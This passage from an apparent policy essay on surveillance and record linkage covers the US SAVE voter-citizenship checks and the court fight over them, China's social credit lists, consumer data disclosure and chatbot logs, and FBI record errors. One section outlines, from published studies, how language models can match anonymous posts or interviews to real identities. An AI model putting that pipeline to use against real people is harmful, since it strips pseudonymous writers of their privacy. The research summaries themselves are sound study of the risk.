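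To run a bulk check, a state official uploads a spreadsheet listing each voter's name, date of birth, reason for the check and either the full Social Security number or its last four digits. SAVE sends the entries to the Social Security Administration, whose computers search the master file. They report separately whether the number, the name and the birth date match, and add the citizenship code and any record of death. If the state supplied only the last four digits and the search finds a match, Homeland Security receives the full number.

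If Social Security's records confirm that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If they don't, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more systems across the federal government, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). An analyst then reviews any case still unresolved, sometimes using paper records. Without an immigration number, the automated search stops and SAVE requests more information from the state.

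States still keep the voter rolls and the Social Security Administration still keeps the master file, but an official with a spreadsheet can use them almost as if they were one file, even though nobody built the National Data Center. A system of links can also gradually acquire a central store of its own. Homeland Security, for example, revised its official description of SAVE's records to include full and partial Social Security numbers.

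The updated SAVE handled more than a million requests a day. Baran had wanted an operator to look into any source that sent an excessive number of inquiries. His alarm was meant to catch people misusing a system, so it would be little help where the managers have made mass inquiries the system's purpose.

### What the checks found

In September 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the updated SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports these figures and the challengers' complaint that the government had never released an error rate. County officials have supplied some of the missing error data by checking their own lists.

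SAVE flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune reported in *A federal tool to check voter citizenship keeps making mistakes* (2026) that more than half of them were citizens, including a man whom the county clerk's own staff had helped to register at his naturalization ceremony. St. Louis County received 691 names. *The Federal Database That Could Upend the Midterm Elections* (2026), a Mother Jones article hostile to the programme, says the county immediately recognized 35 per cent of them as naturalized citizens. A comparison with passport records cut the list to 133, so at least 81 per cent of the original flags were wrong.

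Texas ran all 18 million of its registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724. Counties gave these people 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who didn't reply in time. About a fifth later turned out to be citizens, and the counties put them back. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of the flagged voters in Travis County had proved their citizenship before the check.

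SAVE correctly flagged some noncitizens. Of the 84 people it flagged in Denton County, Texas, 14 had truthfully marked on their forms that they were not citizens, and officials had registered them anyway. Twelve others sent proof of citizenship. The county removed the rest because they did not answer, but that is weak evidence about their citizenship. Because so many people never reply, nobody can work out SAVE's error rate from the replies alone. The St. Louis and Denton figures also differ too much for either to represent the country.

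In most of the known mistakes, SAVE finds the right person's record, but the record is out of date. An immigrant may get a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and has no duty to report the change until he or she applies for a new card or claims a benefit. In the invented example above, an agency could avoid false matches by requiring more points, but that would not help a naturalized citizen whose name, number and birth date already match. Homeland Security's internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 noted that shortfalls in Social Security's citizenship data "could cause incomplete or false results".

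The St. Louis list complicates the arguments of both sides in this dispute. The link to Social Security had produced hundreds of false flags, and a further link to passport records removed most of them. A government that wanted to flag fewer citizens by mistake would therefore have a reason to connect even more files.

### The case against SAVE, and the government's answer

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the changes because the groups had not shown irreparable harm. By the following year, some of the League's members had lost their voter registrations after a SAVE check. On 22 June 2026, she set aside the updated system.

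Sooknanan found that the agencies had broken a ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and the Privacy Act's limits on sharing records. They had also launched the system without the public notice the act requires, then published the notices five months later and made the new system effective immediately. She traced the act back to the outcry over the National Data Center and quoted Carl Kaysen's 1967 testimony in favour of the center. In her account, the agencies had created "a centralized federal database", exactly what Congress had tried to prevent.

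The government's main reply is that Congress ordered it to do this. A 1996 immigration law requires federal officials to answer when a state asks about anyone's citizenship, and bars other laws from restricting the exchange of such information with the immigration authorities. The old SAVE usually couldn't verify the citizenship of people born in the United States. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* reports that government lawyers described the link as following a congressional directive to "break down information silos".

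The Justice Department also denies that SAVE hurts anybody. It stresses that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen and reports only that it can't confirm citizenship. Under the standard agreement, a state must then look for further proof and notify the voter before removing anyone. States never receive Social Security numbers they didn't already have. Out of tens of millions of checks, the challengers could name only four of their members whom a state had asked for proof. All four were in Texas, and two had sent the proof and stayed registered. The department adds that neither lower court found the new version less accurate than the old one.

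The old SAVE could confirm fewer citizens, and the link to Social Security lets a state clear nearly everybody without contacting them. But the old version also required an official to choose each person to check. A bulk check covers everyone, so even a very low failure rate leaves thousands of people who must prove their citizenship for the first time.

The argument about who does the harm is weaker. Two of the three appeals judges who considered the question thought it predictable that states would respond to a flag by demanding proof. The federal government says it only reported a gap in its records, and the state can say it only followed up a federal report. A citizen who loses her registration this way has trouble finding out who made the decision, whereas the builders of a single central file would at least have been easy to identify.

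For much of the summer, SAVE worked differently in different states. The government had settled an earlier lawsuit by promising Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio that it would keep the new features, and in July a federal court in Florida held it to that promise. So Homeland Security restored some features for those four states and kept them off for everyone else. On 4 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's order but sped up the appeal (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*).

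The Supreme Court suspended the order on 25 September. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but lets them investigate individual cases. The majority objected that Sooknanan's order had prevented states from using SAVE in those investigations. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to wrongly flagged citizens. The stay let SAVE operate during the appeal but did not settle whether the system is legal.

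### After the stay

The stay changed less before the November election than either side had predicted. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found five weeks before the election that the search for noncitizens had produced no purge large enough to affect the result. Homeland Security Newswire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* similarly describes SAVE as one more tool for election officials, who can use it only within narrow limits set by state and federal laws. It argues that the dispute over voting has distracted people from the larger question of whether they want the federal government to have a citizenship database at all.

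Individual voters did feel the effects. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Utah wrote to thousands of flagged voters over the summer, and in October sent ballots listing only the federal races to more than 4,000 who hadn't replied. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 people two days before early voting began. The state later confirmed that all citizens on the list could still vote, but Human Rights Watch thinks the letters' vague wording may have discouraged some of them from voting.

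In California, the federal government linked records on voters without the state's help. In October the Justice Department gave the state a list of about 20,000 registered voters whom it considered likely noncitizens, and demanded that officials set their ballots aside. Homeland Security had made the list by checking a public copy of the voter roll against government records and LexisNexis, a commercial research service, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026). No single law or agency governed all three sources.

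The list was poor. IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Tries To Block 20,000 California Voters' Ballots Over Citizenship Claims* reports that Los Angeles County examined 200 of the records and found that 112 belonged to inactive or cancelled registrations. Most of the people checked were therefore unlikely to be casting ballots, though this doesn't show whether they were citizens. A district judge refused to hold back the ballots, and on 30 October an appeals panel also refused, with one judge dissenting. The News International's *US appeals court ends legal fight over 20,000 California election ballots* reports that the Justice Department dropped the case after the election.

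In March 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use SAVE and other records to compile a list of adult citizens for every state. The project faces a legal challenge, and it missed the order's deadline of 60 days before the election. If it succeeds, the government will have something much closer to the file that people feared in 1966. It will have linked records first and built the file afterward, the reverse of the sequence that critics of the National Data Center expected.

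### China's missing score

Foreign accounts of China's social credit system show that the idea of one central file still appeals to people. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to build the system by 2020, and many Western politicians and reporters took it to mean that the state would calculate a single number for each citizen. In 2018 Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, called social credit an Orwellian system for controlling nearly every part of human life.

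China has never had a national score of that kind. In *Social Credit* (2023), Vincent Brussee, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes a fragmented set of programmes under different ministries and local governments. Many of these programmes deal with companies that break regulations. The idea of a universal score seems to have come from confusing them with the points that some cities, most famously Rongcheng, tried giving residents, and with Sesame Credit, a commercial rating run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

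The part with the clearest effect on individuals is the list that China's highest court has published since 2013 of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt they could afford. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on many high-speed trains, and the ban has stopped millions of purchases. Enforcing it doesn't require a score or a dossier, because the ticket seller only has to compare the buyer's identity number with the numbers on the list.

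Anyone who looked for a single social credit score in China would have wrongly believed that one system rated everything a person did. They might then have stopped worrying when they learned that no such system existed, even though the travel ban was real.

### Linking people by what they write

Until recently, linking two files required shared fields, such as a name or a number. Someone who wrote under a false name on one website and their real name on another had some protection, because a computer could not easily compare the writing and a human investigator might need hours. Acker's point about punch cards was that drudgery had protected people's privacy. This remained true of ordinary writing long after it had stopped being true of government files.

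Language models can now do much of this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues had a model read a person's posts and pick out clues to identity, such as a job, a town or a hobby. A search then found the profiles with the most similar clues, and a model compared the best of these and decided whether any belonged to the same person. In one test they matched users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In their best results, the method found 68 per cent of the true pairs, with 90 per cent of its links correct. The best older method found almost none of the pairs at that level of accuracy.

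Fellegi and Sunter's arithmetic helps explain why this works. In a file of 10 million people, a pair of records needs a little over 23 points to reach even odds of a match. A clue that fits one person in a thousand is worth up to about 10 points, so three unrelated clues of that kind are enough. Most people who post for years under a false name reveal at least three. The model adds the ability to find such clues in ordinary prose and to flag "my lab in Zurich" and a Swiss university on a CV as possibly the same fact.

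People can also be identified from anonymized interviews. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without their names. Using widely available models that could search the web, Li linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, and in some cases this was enough to identify the speaker.

Both studies probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Lermen's team needed known matches to score its results, so it used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, or split a single account in two. Someone hiding from a government may reveal much less. Scientists talking about their own research are also unusually easy to find. And a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets one link in ten wrong, which would be serious if the police acted on it.

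### Do AI forecasts still picture one file?

Forecasts about AI mostly don't assume that surveillance needs one central file. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about who commands an AI workforce, and their scenarios don't depend on where records are kept. The AI Now Institute describes banks, employers and courts that each judge people with their own system, an arrangement very different from the central card file of 1966.

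Amodei's scenario, in which a government uses AI to read everybody's messages and list the dissenters, comes closest to the old image. The messages don't need to be in one place, and the research on anonymous text makes reading and linking them more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. But his scenario still assumes a single reader with access to everything, and getting that access is a large part of the problem. To check voters, Homeland Security needed agreements with the states, a link to another department, a public copy of California's roll and a commercial service, and courts or states hindered it at several points. A government without independent courts would meet less resistance, which is one reason Amodei ranks China first.

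The idea of a single central file has lasted longer in arguments about current policy than in forecasts. The groups that sued over SAVE called it a "master database of U.S. Citizens". This made sense as a legal strategy, since Congress had written its privacy laws with data banks in mind. But it lets the Justice Department respond that states see only whether the government could confirm a person's citizenship, and that most of the records never leave the agencies that hold them. Both statements can be true while a naturalized citizen in Texas loses her voter registration. The next bulk check would still flag her even if Homeland Security deleted every Social Security number it had received through SAVE.

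Rules about questions would limit this kind of surveillance better than rules about storage. They would cover who may ask, about how many people at a time, and what an official may do when the answer is uncertain. Baran proposed rules of this sort for government computers in 1966. They would be harder to apply to language models, because a person with a laptop and a list of usernames doesn't need any agency's permission.

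## Who hands over the data, and why?

Mainframe-era critics mostly pictured a government that compelled people to supply the information in its files. The National Data Center would have started mainly with tax and social security records, which people had little choice about supplying.

But people also hand over a lot of data because they want something in return, such as a loan, a discount or a free email account. The critics did notice some of these records, such as the credit file on Packard's list. Holt's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* quotes the questions that Jack Star thought "any snooper with a computer" could answer in 1968, including whether you paid your bills promptly and whether you were willing to talk to salesmen. But the critics mostly left out why people would keep supplying such facts and why firms would spend money to collect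 them.

### How a discount becomes a record

A supermarket, for example, can't tailor discounts to customers without knowing what they buy, so it asks them to identify themselves at the till with a loyalty card. It then earns money from the records, because food manufacturers will pay to reach likely buyers. Some of that money funds better discounts, which attract more customers and produce more records. If a detective later wants to know what somebody bought, the government, which never ordered anyone to report their groceries, can buy the records or demand them.

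Search engines, email and social networks work in a similar way, except that users get a free service instead of a discount, and the company earns money from advertising instead of manufacturers' payments. Refusing is easy at first but becomes harder as the service improves and competitors with less data fall behind. Someone who leaves usually can't take back what the company has already learned.

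Credit bureaus ran a version of this loop before computers. To get loans, borrowers let lenders report on them to the bureaus, and lenders paid the bureaus for reports on other borrowers. Data brokers go further and sell information about people who may never have dealt with them. History News Network reports that police and federal agencies regularly buy personal data from private companies, sometimes because laws such as the Privacy Act of 1974 prevent them from collecting it directly.

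### Why Congress left the companies alone

The historian Margaret O'Mara thinks legislators helped make this loop possible. In a 2018 newspaper article excerpted in History News Network's *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s*, she argues that they demanded openness about data instead of limiting how much anyone could collect, and that they made rules for government but not for private industry. In her view, these choices allowed today's technology giants to become as large and powerful as they are.

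O'Mara notes that mainframes already processed medical information and even records of which cereal families bought, and that no law limited what kind of data anyone could gather. Regulators had largely left targeted marketing alone because it was inexact, but computers made it much more precise.

Holt's related argument, that private companies filled the gap left by the data center's failure, is less convincing than O'Mara's. The center would have held copies of government tapes, and shops and lenders had their own reasons to keep files on customers whether or not it existed. O'Mara's explanation depends only on the absence of rules for companies.

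Congress deliberately left companies out of the Privacy Act. History News Network describes how the act's supporters repeatedly assured colleagues that it would apply only to government. Some senators had considered commercial files but saw government inspectors as the greater danger. They thought that a federal commission investigating a company's data would be as bad as the Army's surveillance of civilians.

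Ozer (2025) treats 1972 as the turning point. California added a right to privacy to its constitution that year, and a federal committee began to consider how to protect people in the computer age. But the country ended the decade without a comprehensive federal privacy law. Ozer argues that it had settled for weak procedural safeguards that accommodated business profit as well as government surveillance.

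Several leading writers of the mainframe era were concerned about data collection beyond the government. Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* discussed credit and employment records, and Miller's *The Assault on Privacy* examined credit bureaus. According to The Hedgehog Review, critics in the 1960s counted corporations and marketers among the "intruders", and Senator Long's book on the subject had "Government and Industry" in its subtitle. But the word "intruders" implies that data is taken without permission, and people later handed over much of it willingly.

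In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Sarah Igo traces people's willingness to share personal data partly to the celebrity culture and public confessions of the 1990s, which left them "primed to participate" when social networks arrived. That may explain why people post about their private lives, but not why they let shops record their purchases through loyalty cards.

Covering companies may not have been enough either. The European Union's main privacy law does apply to them, but Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) note in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* that the legal basis companies most often invoke is the user's consent. If people agree to almost anything, a law that relies on consent will not stop the loop.

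### Pizza and digital wallets

In autumn 2014 a student club offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 in Bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the giveaway to study the privacy choices of the 3,108 students who signed up.

The sign-up form asked for friends' email addresses. Some students entered only invalid ones, which the researchers took as an attempt to protect their friends. A randomly chosen half of the students also received a request that offered a free pizza. In that half, 5 per cent gave only invalid addresses without the pizza offer and 2.5 per cent did so with it. Students who had said they cared about privacy responded to the pizza much like everyone else.

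The offer of pizza had little effect on whether students gave up their friends' privacy. About 95 per cent had not blocked the first request, which offered nothing, and the pizza made a net difference of only about 40 students out of 1,543. A change in wording may have contributed to that difference. The first request asked for five friends whose Bitcoin addresses the student would like to know, while the other asked for three friends to share the pizza with, and people may find it more natural to name friends for a meal. The friends had no say in either case, although the addresses were theirs.

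The students next had to pick one of four wallets, the programs or services that hold Bitcoin, and their choice affected their privacy. Some wallets worked like banks, so a company could see every transaction but the public could not. An open-source wallet called Electrum didn't rely on a company and was harder for the government to track, but it recorded transactions on Bitcoin's public ledger.

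The researchers listed the wallets in random order. When a bank-like wallet came first, 78 per cent of students chose a bank-like wallet, compared with 65 per cent when one did not. Electrum was the choice of 12 per cent of students when it was listed first and 8 per cent when it was not. Half the students saw a chart comparing the wallets' privacy features, but the chart hardly reduced the effect of the order.

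Reassurance also had an effect. Some students read about an encryption program that would protect the message containing their wallet address but not their later transactions. Among students with bank-like wallets, those who read this were 3.8 percentage points more likely to link the wallet to a bank account, which made their spending easier for the government to trace. The researchers call these results only suggestive because the groups were small.

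Athey and colleagues offered two opposite readings of their findings. People may need protection from small incentives and misleading presentation, or they may say in surveys that they value privacy because saying so commits them to nothing, while their choices show what they really want. The wallet results favour the first reading, since shuffling a list can't have changed how much the students valued privacy. In the later version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), Athey, Catalini and colleagues conclude that telling people about data collection and letting them choose is unlikely to protect them.

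### Is there a privacy paradox?

Since 2007 researchers have used the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Solove (2021) describes many examples in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. In a German experiment, two online shops sold the same DVDs. One asked for the buyer's year of birth and favourite colour, while the other charged a euro less but asked for date of birth and monthly income. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper shop, although 75 per cent had reported a very strong interest in data protection. In another study, people rated Gmail's automated scanning of their messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, yet only about 35 per cent would pay for a version without it, and their median offer was $15 a year.

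Some commentators infer from these studies that people don't value privacy much and that governments should regulate it less. Solove replies that the studies measure how people judge specific risks, not how much they value privacy in general. A person can consistently accept the risk of giving one shop a few facts to buy a cheap DVD and tell a survey that privacy matters to society, much as someone can take a risk on an icy road and still support road safety laws. Customers who share information with a company also don't give up all privacy, because they may still expect the company to keep the information secure and not pass it on.

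Attempts to put a price on privacy support part of his argument. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone 2026) reports an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to make their information public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is usually about three. The apparent value of privacy therefore depends heavily on whether people start with it or have to buy it, and when companies collect data by default, people start without it.

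Cofone thinks people disclose mainly because they can't estimate the risk, and he tested this against the idea that they give in to temptation. He offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher worth $7 if a website could publish their name and favourite drink, or $5 if it could not. They could choose immediately or wait a week and learn more about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same date either way. Someone who fears temptation should pay to lock in the $5 voucher early, while someone who lacks information should pay to wait. So Cofone charged one group a dollar to wait and another a dollar to decide at once.

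| Group | Private voucher now | Disclosure now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone attributes the jump to 61 per cent to a preference for keeping options open. But waiting paid a dollar more in that group, so people who cared only about money would also have waited. In the direct comparison, 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in privacy. That difference could easily be chance, and Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. Still, a quarter of the people with a free choice gave up $2 to keep a trivial fact off a website.

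A 2019 study described by Solove found that people with technical training were unwilling to pay for privacy, even though they understood the risks of phone apps better than most. This suggests that lack of information is not the main reason people disclose their data. Still, they may have known how an app collects data without knowing what its owner would do with the data ten years later. Solove doubts anyone could know enough, because thousands of organizations combine and reuse personal data over many years. He wants the law to regulate how they do this instead of giving people more settings to manage.

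### Giving in

Someone who believes companies will get their data anyway has little reason to refuse a discount for it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as wanting control over what companies know and feeling unable to get it. They consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that companies' routine practices encourage the feeling of helplessness, which makes that feeling partly a product of the loop.

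Surveys have found that many Americans are resigned to having little control over their data. Researchers count people as resigned if they agree both that they want control over what marketers learn about them online and that they have come to believe they have little. By this measure, 58 per cent of Americans were resigned in 2015 and 74 per cent in 2022, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. When the same surveys asked whether people would let a supermarket collect information about them in return for discounts, 43 per cent said yes in 2015 and 47 per cent in 2022.

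It is harder to show that people said yes because they were resigned. *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, found that 57 per cent of those who accepted the deal in 2015 were resigned, almost exactly the share in the whole population. It reported no statistical relationship between being resigned and accepting discounts.

Resigned people seem to have been more likely to take the deal in 2022. They made up 81 per cent of those who accepted. Combined with the other percentages, this implies that about 51 per cent of resigned people accepted, compared with about 34 per cent of everyone else. Still, nearly half of the resigned people refused, and half of those who accepted thought such exchanges were fair, so some people evidently felt powerless and also liked the discount.

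The case against treating these agreements as informed consent is stronger. In the 2022 survey, Turow and colleagues gave 2,014 adults a true-or-false quiz about how companies use data, and 77 per cent got no more than nine of the 17 questions right. Only 18 per cent knew that the main federal law on medical privacy doesn't stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers. But teaching people more might not change what they do. In the 2015 survey, the people who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, and among resigned people, those who knew more were more likely to accept the discounts.

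How voluntary a disclosure is therefore depends on what the person would lose by refusing and how much they understand. A shopper can refuse a loyalty card and pay a little more for groceries. A family that needs a mortgage can't realistically refuse a credit check, and the MIT students' friends had no chance to refuse.

### What people tell chatbots

Chatbots have given people a new reason to disclose information, because the answers usually improve when users explain more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, reported that by July 2025 about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT and sending about 18 billion messages. More than 70 per cent of use was unrelated to paid work.

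Only 1.9 per cent of the messages in the sample were about relationships or personal reflection. At 18 billion messages a week, that would still be about 340 million. The category also leaves out a lot of personal information, since someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord or a blood test result may reveal as much as someone who asks about their marriage.

Companies use these conversations for more than answering questions. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on a user's past chats. This saves people from repeating themselves but also makes a long-used chatbot harder to leave. That August, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train models on their conversations. If they agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The switch was set to "on" by default, which matters if people choose as the MIT students did.

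Advertising followed in December 2025, when Meta began in most countries to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. Meta said it would not use sensitive subjects such as health or religion for advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It said advertisers would not see conversations and that advertisements would not affect the answers. But a company can earn money from a conversation without showing it to advertisers, because it only has to match the advertisement to the subject.

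Courts can also get access to the records. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September. The judge later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Although the publishers wanted only evidence about their articles, users lost the deletion they had been promised.

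Police have begun to ask for user data as well. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known federal search warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. The Homeland Security investigators were pursuing the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who had mentioned his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. A judge had approved the request, which concerned one suspect in a serious case, so it was very different from the mass surveillance that people feared in the 1960s. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, but that these conversations lack the legal protection of talks with a doctor or lawyer.

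A company that makes money when people confide in it also has a reason to protect what they say. OpenAI fought the preservation order, and customers might stop confiding in a chatbot that routinely passed their words to the police. So the last step of the loop, handing the data to the state, is less automatic than the earlier ones. A state can still compel a company to cooperate, or offer it money to do so, and the user may never find out.

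### Willing users in forecasts about AI

Mainframe-era forecasters were right that governments would want commercial records once they existed, but they wrongly expected most data to be collected through coercion or intrusion. They gave little thought to how useful the services collecting the data would be, which is why people keep supplying it even when they dislike the collection.

*Gradual Disempowerment* avoids this mistake most completely, because it describes people and institutions handing over one function after another for good reasons. Hadshar's scenario also depends on willing users, since nobody forces the president to rely on Apex AI's technology.

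Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be voluntary, but slow, with the longest delays in courts and hospitals. ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly individuals can take up a free service, but it is weaker evidence about those institutions. The AI Now Institute describes both willing use of familiar software and automated judgements by banks and employers, which applicants did not choose.

The account by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar relies more on secrecy and exclusive access. But in their military scenario, the seizure of power still depends on officials having earlier bought robot soldiers openly and willingly. MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about ordinary users because their argument concerns a leader that outgrows its rivals.

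Amodei describes both data that people volunteer and data that a government intercepts. The AI agents in his forecast can influence people's opinions because they have learned about those people over years of use. The government in his forecast intercepts communications to list dissenters, but it might not need to intercept so much, because many people have already explained their views to a chatbot and a few companies hold the records.

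## Do surveillance and decision systems work as designed?

A government or firm that holds people's records still has to draw the right conclusions from them, and its systems have to act on those conclusions as it intends. In the 1960s, both promoters and critics of large computers mostly assumed that this would happen. Ruggles and Packard disagreed about whether anyone should build one integrated file of people's records, but both assumed that it would lead to correct conclusions about people. Ruggles expected it to give economists reliable tables, and Packard expected it to give officials power over everyone in it.

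Cornelius Gallagher was an exception. According to Kraus, he described five dangers of a data center to a computer conference in April 1967: errors in the data, distortions from malfunctioning equipment, misuse by people who worked with the data, misuse by people who reached it remotely, and breaches of confidentiality rules. Errors and malfunctions can hurt people even if everyone who runs the computer is honest, so the Census Bureau's record of keeping secrets, which the economists liked to cite, did not address those two dangers.

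### What the FBI's records got wrong

In 1979 researchers for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took 400 criminal records from the FBI's outgoing mail. They picked one recent arrest from each and asked the local district attorney what had happened in the case. They did the same with 400 records the bureau had sent from a newer, computerized file at its National Crime Information Center. OTA's *An Assessment of Alternatives for a National Computerized Criminal History System* (1982) gives the results for the arrests they could check.

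| Result | Older file | Computerized file |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the case missing | 68 | 48 |
| Otherwise incomplete | 12 | 7 |
| Inaccurate | 34 | 32 |
| Ambiguous | 11 | 4 |
| Complete, accurate and unambiguous | 43 (26%) | 74 (45%) |
| Arrests checked | 168 | 165 |

The most common fault was a record that showed an arrest but not what the court decided. Federal rules gave local agencies 120 days to report an outcome. In the older file, 49 of the missing outcomes were overdue, and one of those cases had ended in December 1964.

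The samples were small, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and they covered only records that the FBI sent out, not everything it held. But the audit probably understated the problem, because the researchers excluded arrests for which local officials could find no court file. These accounted for 55 of the 257 replies about the computerized file. In such cases, the authorities had usually dropped the charges before the person reached court.

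Kenneth Laudon of the City University of New York, who directed part of the contract research for OTA, published an article on the same record system in 1986, *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems*. *The New York Times* had reported in August 1985 that, according to the FBI, 12,000 faulty reports on suspects went out every day.

State files had similar faults. *Data Quality of Criminal History Records* (Belair, 1985) describes a 1977 audit in New York that compared 2,210 arrest entries with the files of the Manhattan Criminal Court. Only 27 per cent of the entries had complete outcomes. In Illinois, auditors reviewed about 1.24 million arrests in 1983 and found that nearly 59 per cent had no recorded outcome. The state had received many of the missing outcomes, but its computer could not accept a court's decision that arrived before the prosecutor's charges.

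Computers sometimes reduced these errors and were not their main cause. In 1979, states with computerized systems received about 71 per cent of case outcomes, compared with 50 per cent in states that relied on paper. The bigger problem was that the central files depended on thousands of courts and police forces, many of which had little use for the information they were supposed to send. One participant at a conference Belair drew on said that "the cop on the street" cared about arrests, not about how the cases ended.

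Decades later, criminal history records had fewer gaps but were still incomplete. *Improving the Completeness of Washington's Criminal History Records Database* (2015), by the Washington State Auditor's Office, reports that a third of the outcomes courts recorded in 2012 were missing from the state's database. Most of the missing outcomes were for lesser offences such as drunk driving. *Criminal Record Checks for Employment*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that states had made their records more complete but still faced difficulties.

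Belair notes that mistakes in these files tended to make people look worse than they were, because the files often omitted a dismissal or acquittal, and the charges at arrest were usually more serious than those that led to a conviction. More than half of the requests to the FBI's older file in 1981 came from outside the criminal justice system, so a missing outcome could lose someone a job or a licence as well as bail.

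The people who kept the records had much less to lose than the people named in them. Belair describes a man named Menard, whom Los Angeles police held for two days and then released without charge. He spent nine years trying to get the arrest removed from the FBI's files. Although 21 jurisdictions had penalties for breaking the rules on criminal records, Belair found no reported case of an official being prosecuted for failing to report the outcome of an arrest.

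### When an accurate system is usually wrong

Better records would not have solved every problem, because even a very accurate system makes mostly false accusations when it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose a government screens 10 million people to find 1,000 who are planning a violent crime (all numbers here are invented). If the system catches 95 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 950 planners and about 10,000 innocent people.

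It therefore flags 950 planners. But it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 9,999 people, so under 9 per cent of its about 10,950 flags are right. In general, the proportion of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people who are true cases, *s* is the share of true cases that the system catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

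The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| The system catches every planner | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9.1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 950 | about 1,000 | 48.7% |
| It screens only 100,000 suspects, who include all 1,000 planners | 950 | 99 | 90.6% |

Catching every planner hardly helps, because the false flags come from the millions of people who aren't planning anything. Narrowing the search helps most. Nine in ten of the software's flags are wrong when a government runs it on the whole population, but only one in ten is wrong when investigators run it on people they already have good reason to suspect.

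The owner of such a system might be quite satisfied with it. It narrows 10 million people down to about 10,950 and misses only 50 planners, which is very useful to a police force that can check each name. The effect on the 9,999 innocent people it flags depends on the check. A detective who spends an hour on the records and closes the file does them little harm. But an agency can save money by making flagged people prove their innocence, much as Texas counties did when they gave voters flagged by SAVE 30 days to prove their citizenship.

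### Debts, benefits and faces

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that people who had received welfare payments reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

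In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. The scheme averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight in which she claimed. The government then bills her for the benefits she was supposedly overpaid. Both agencies' records are correct and the government has linked them to the right person, but it has wrongly assumed that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

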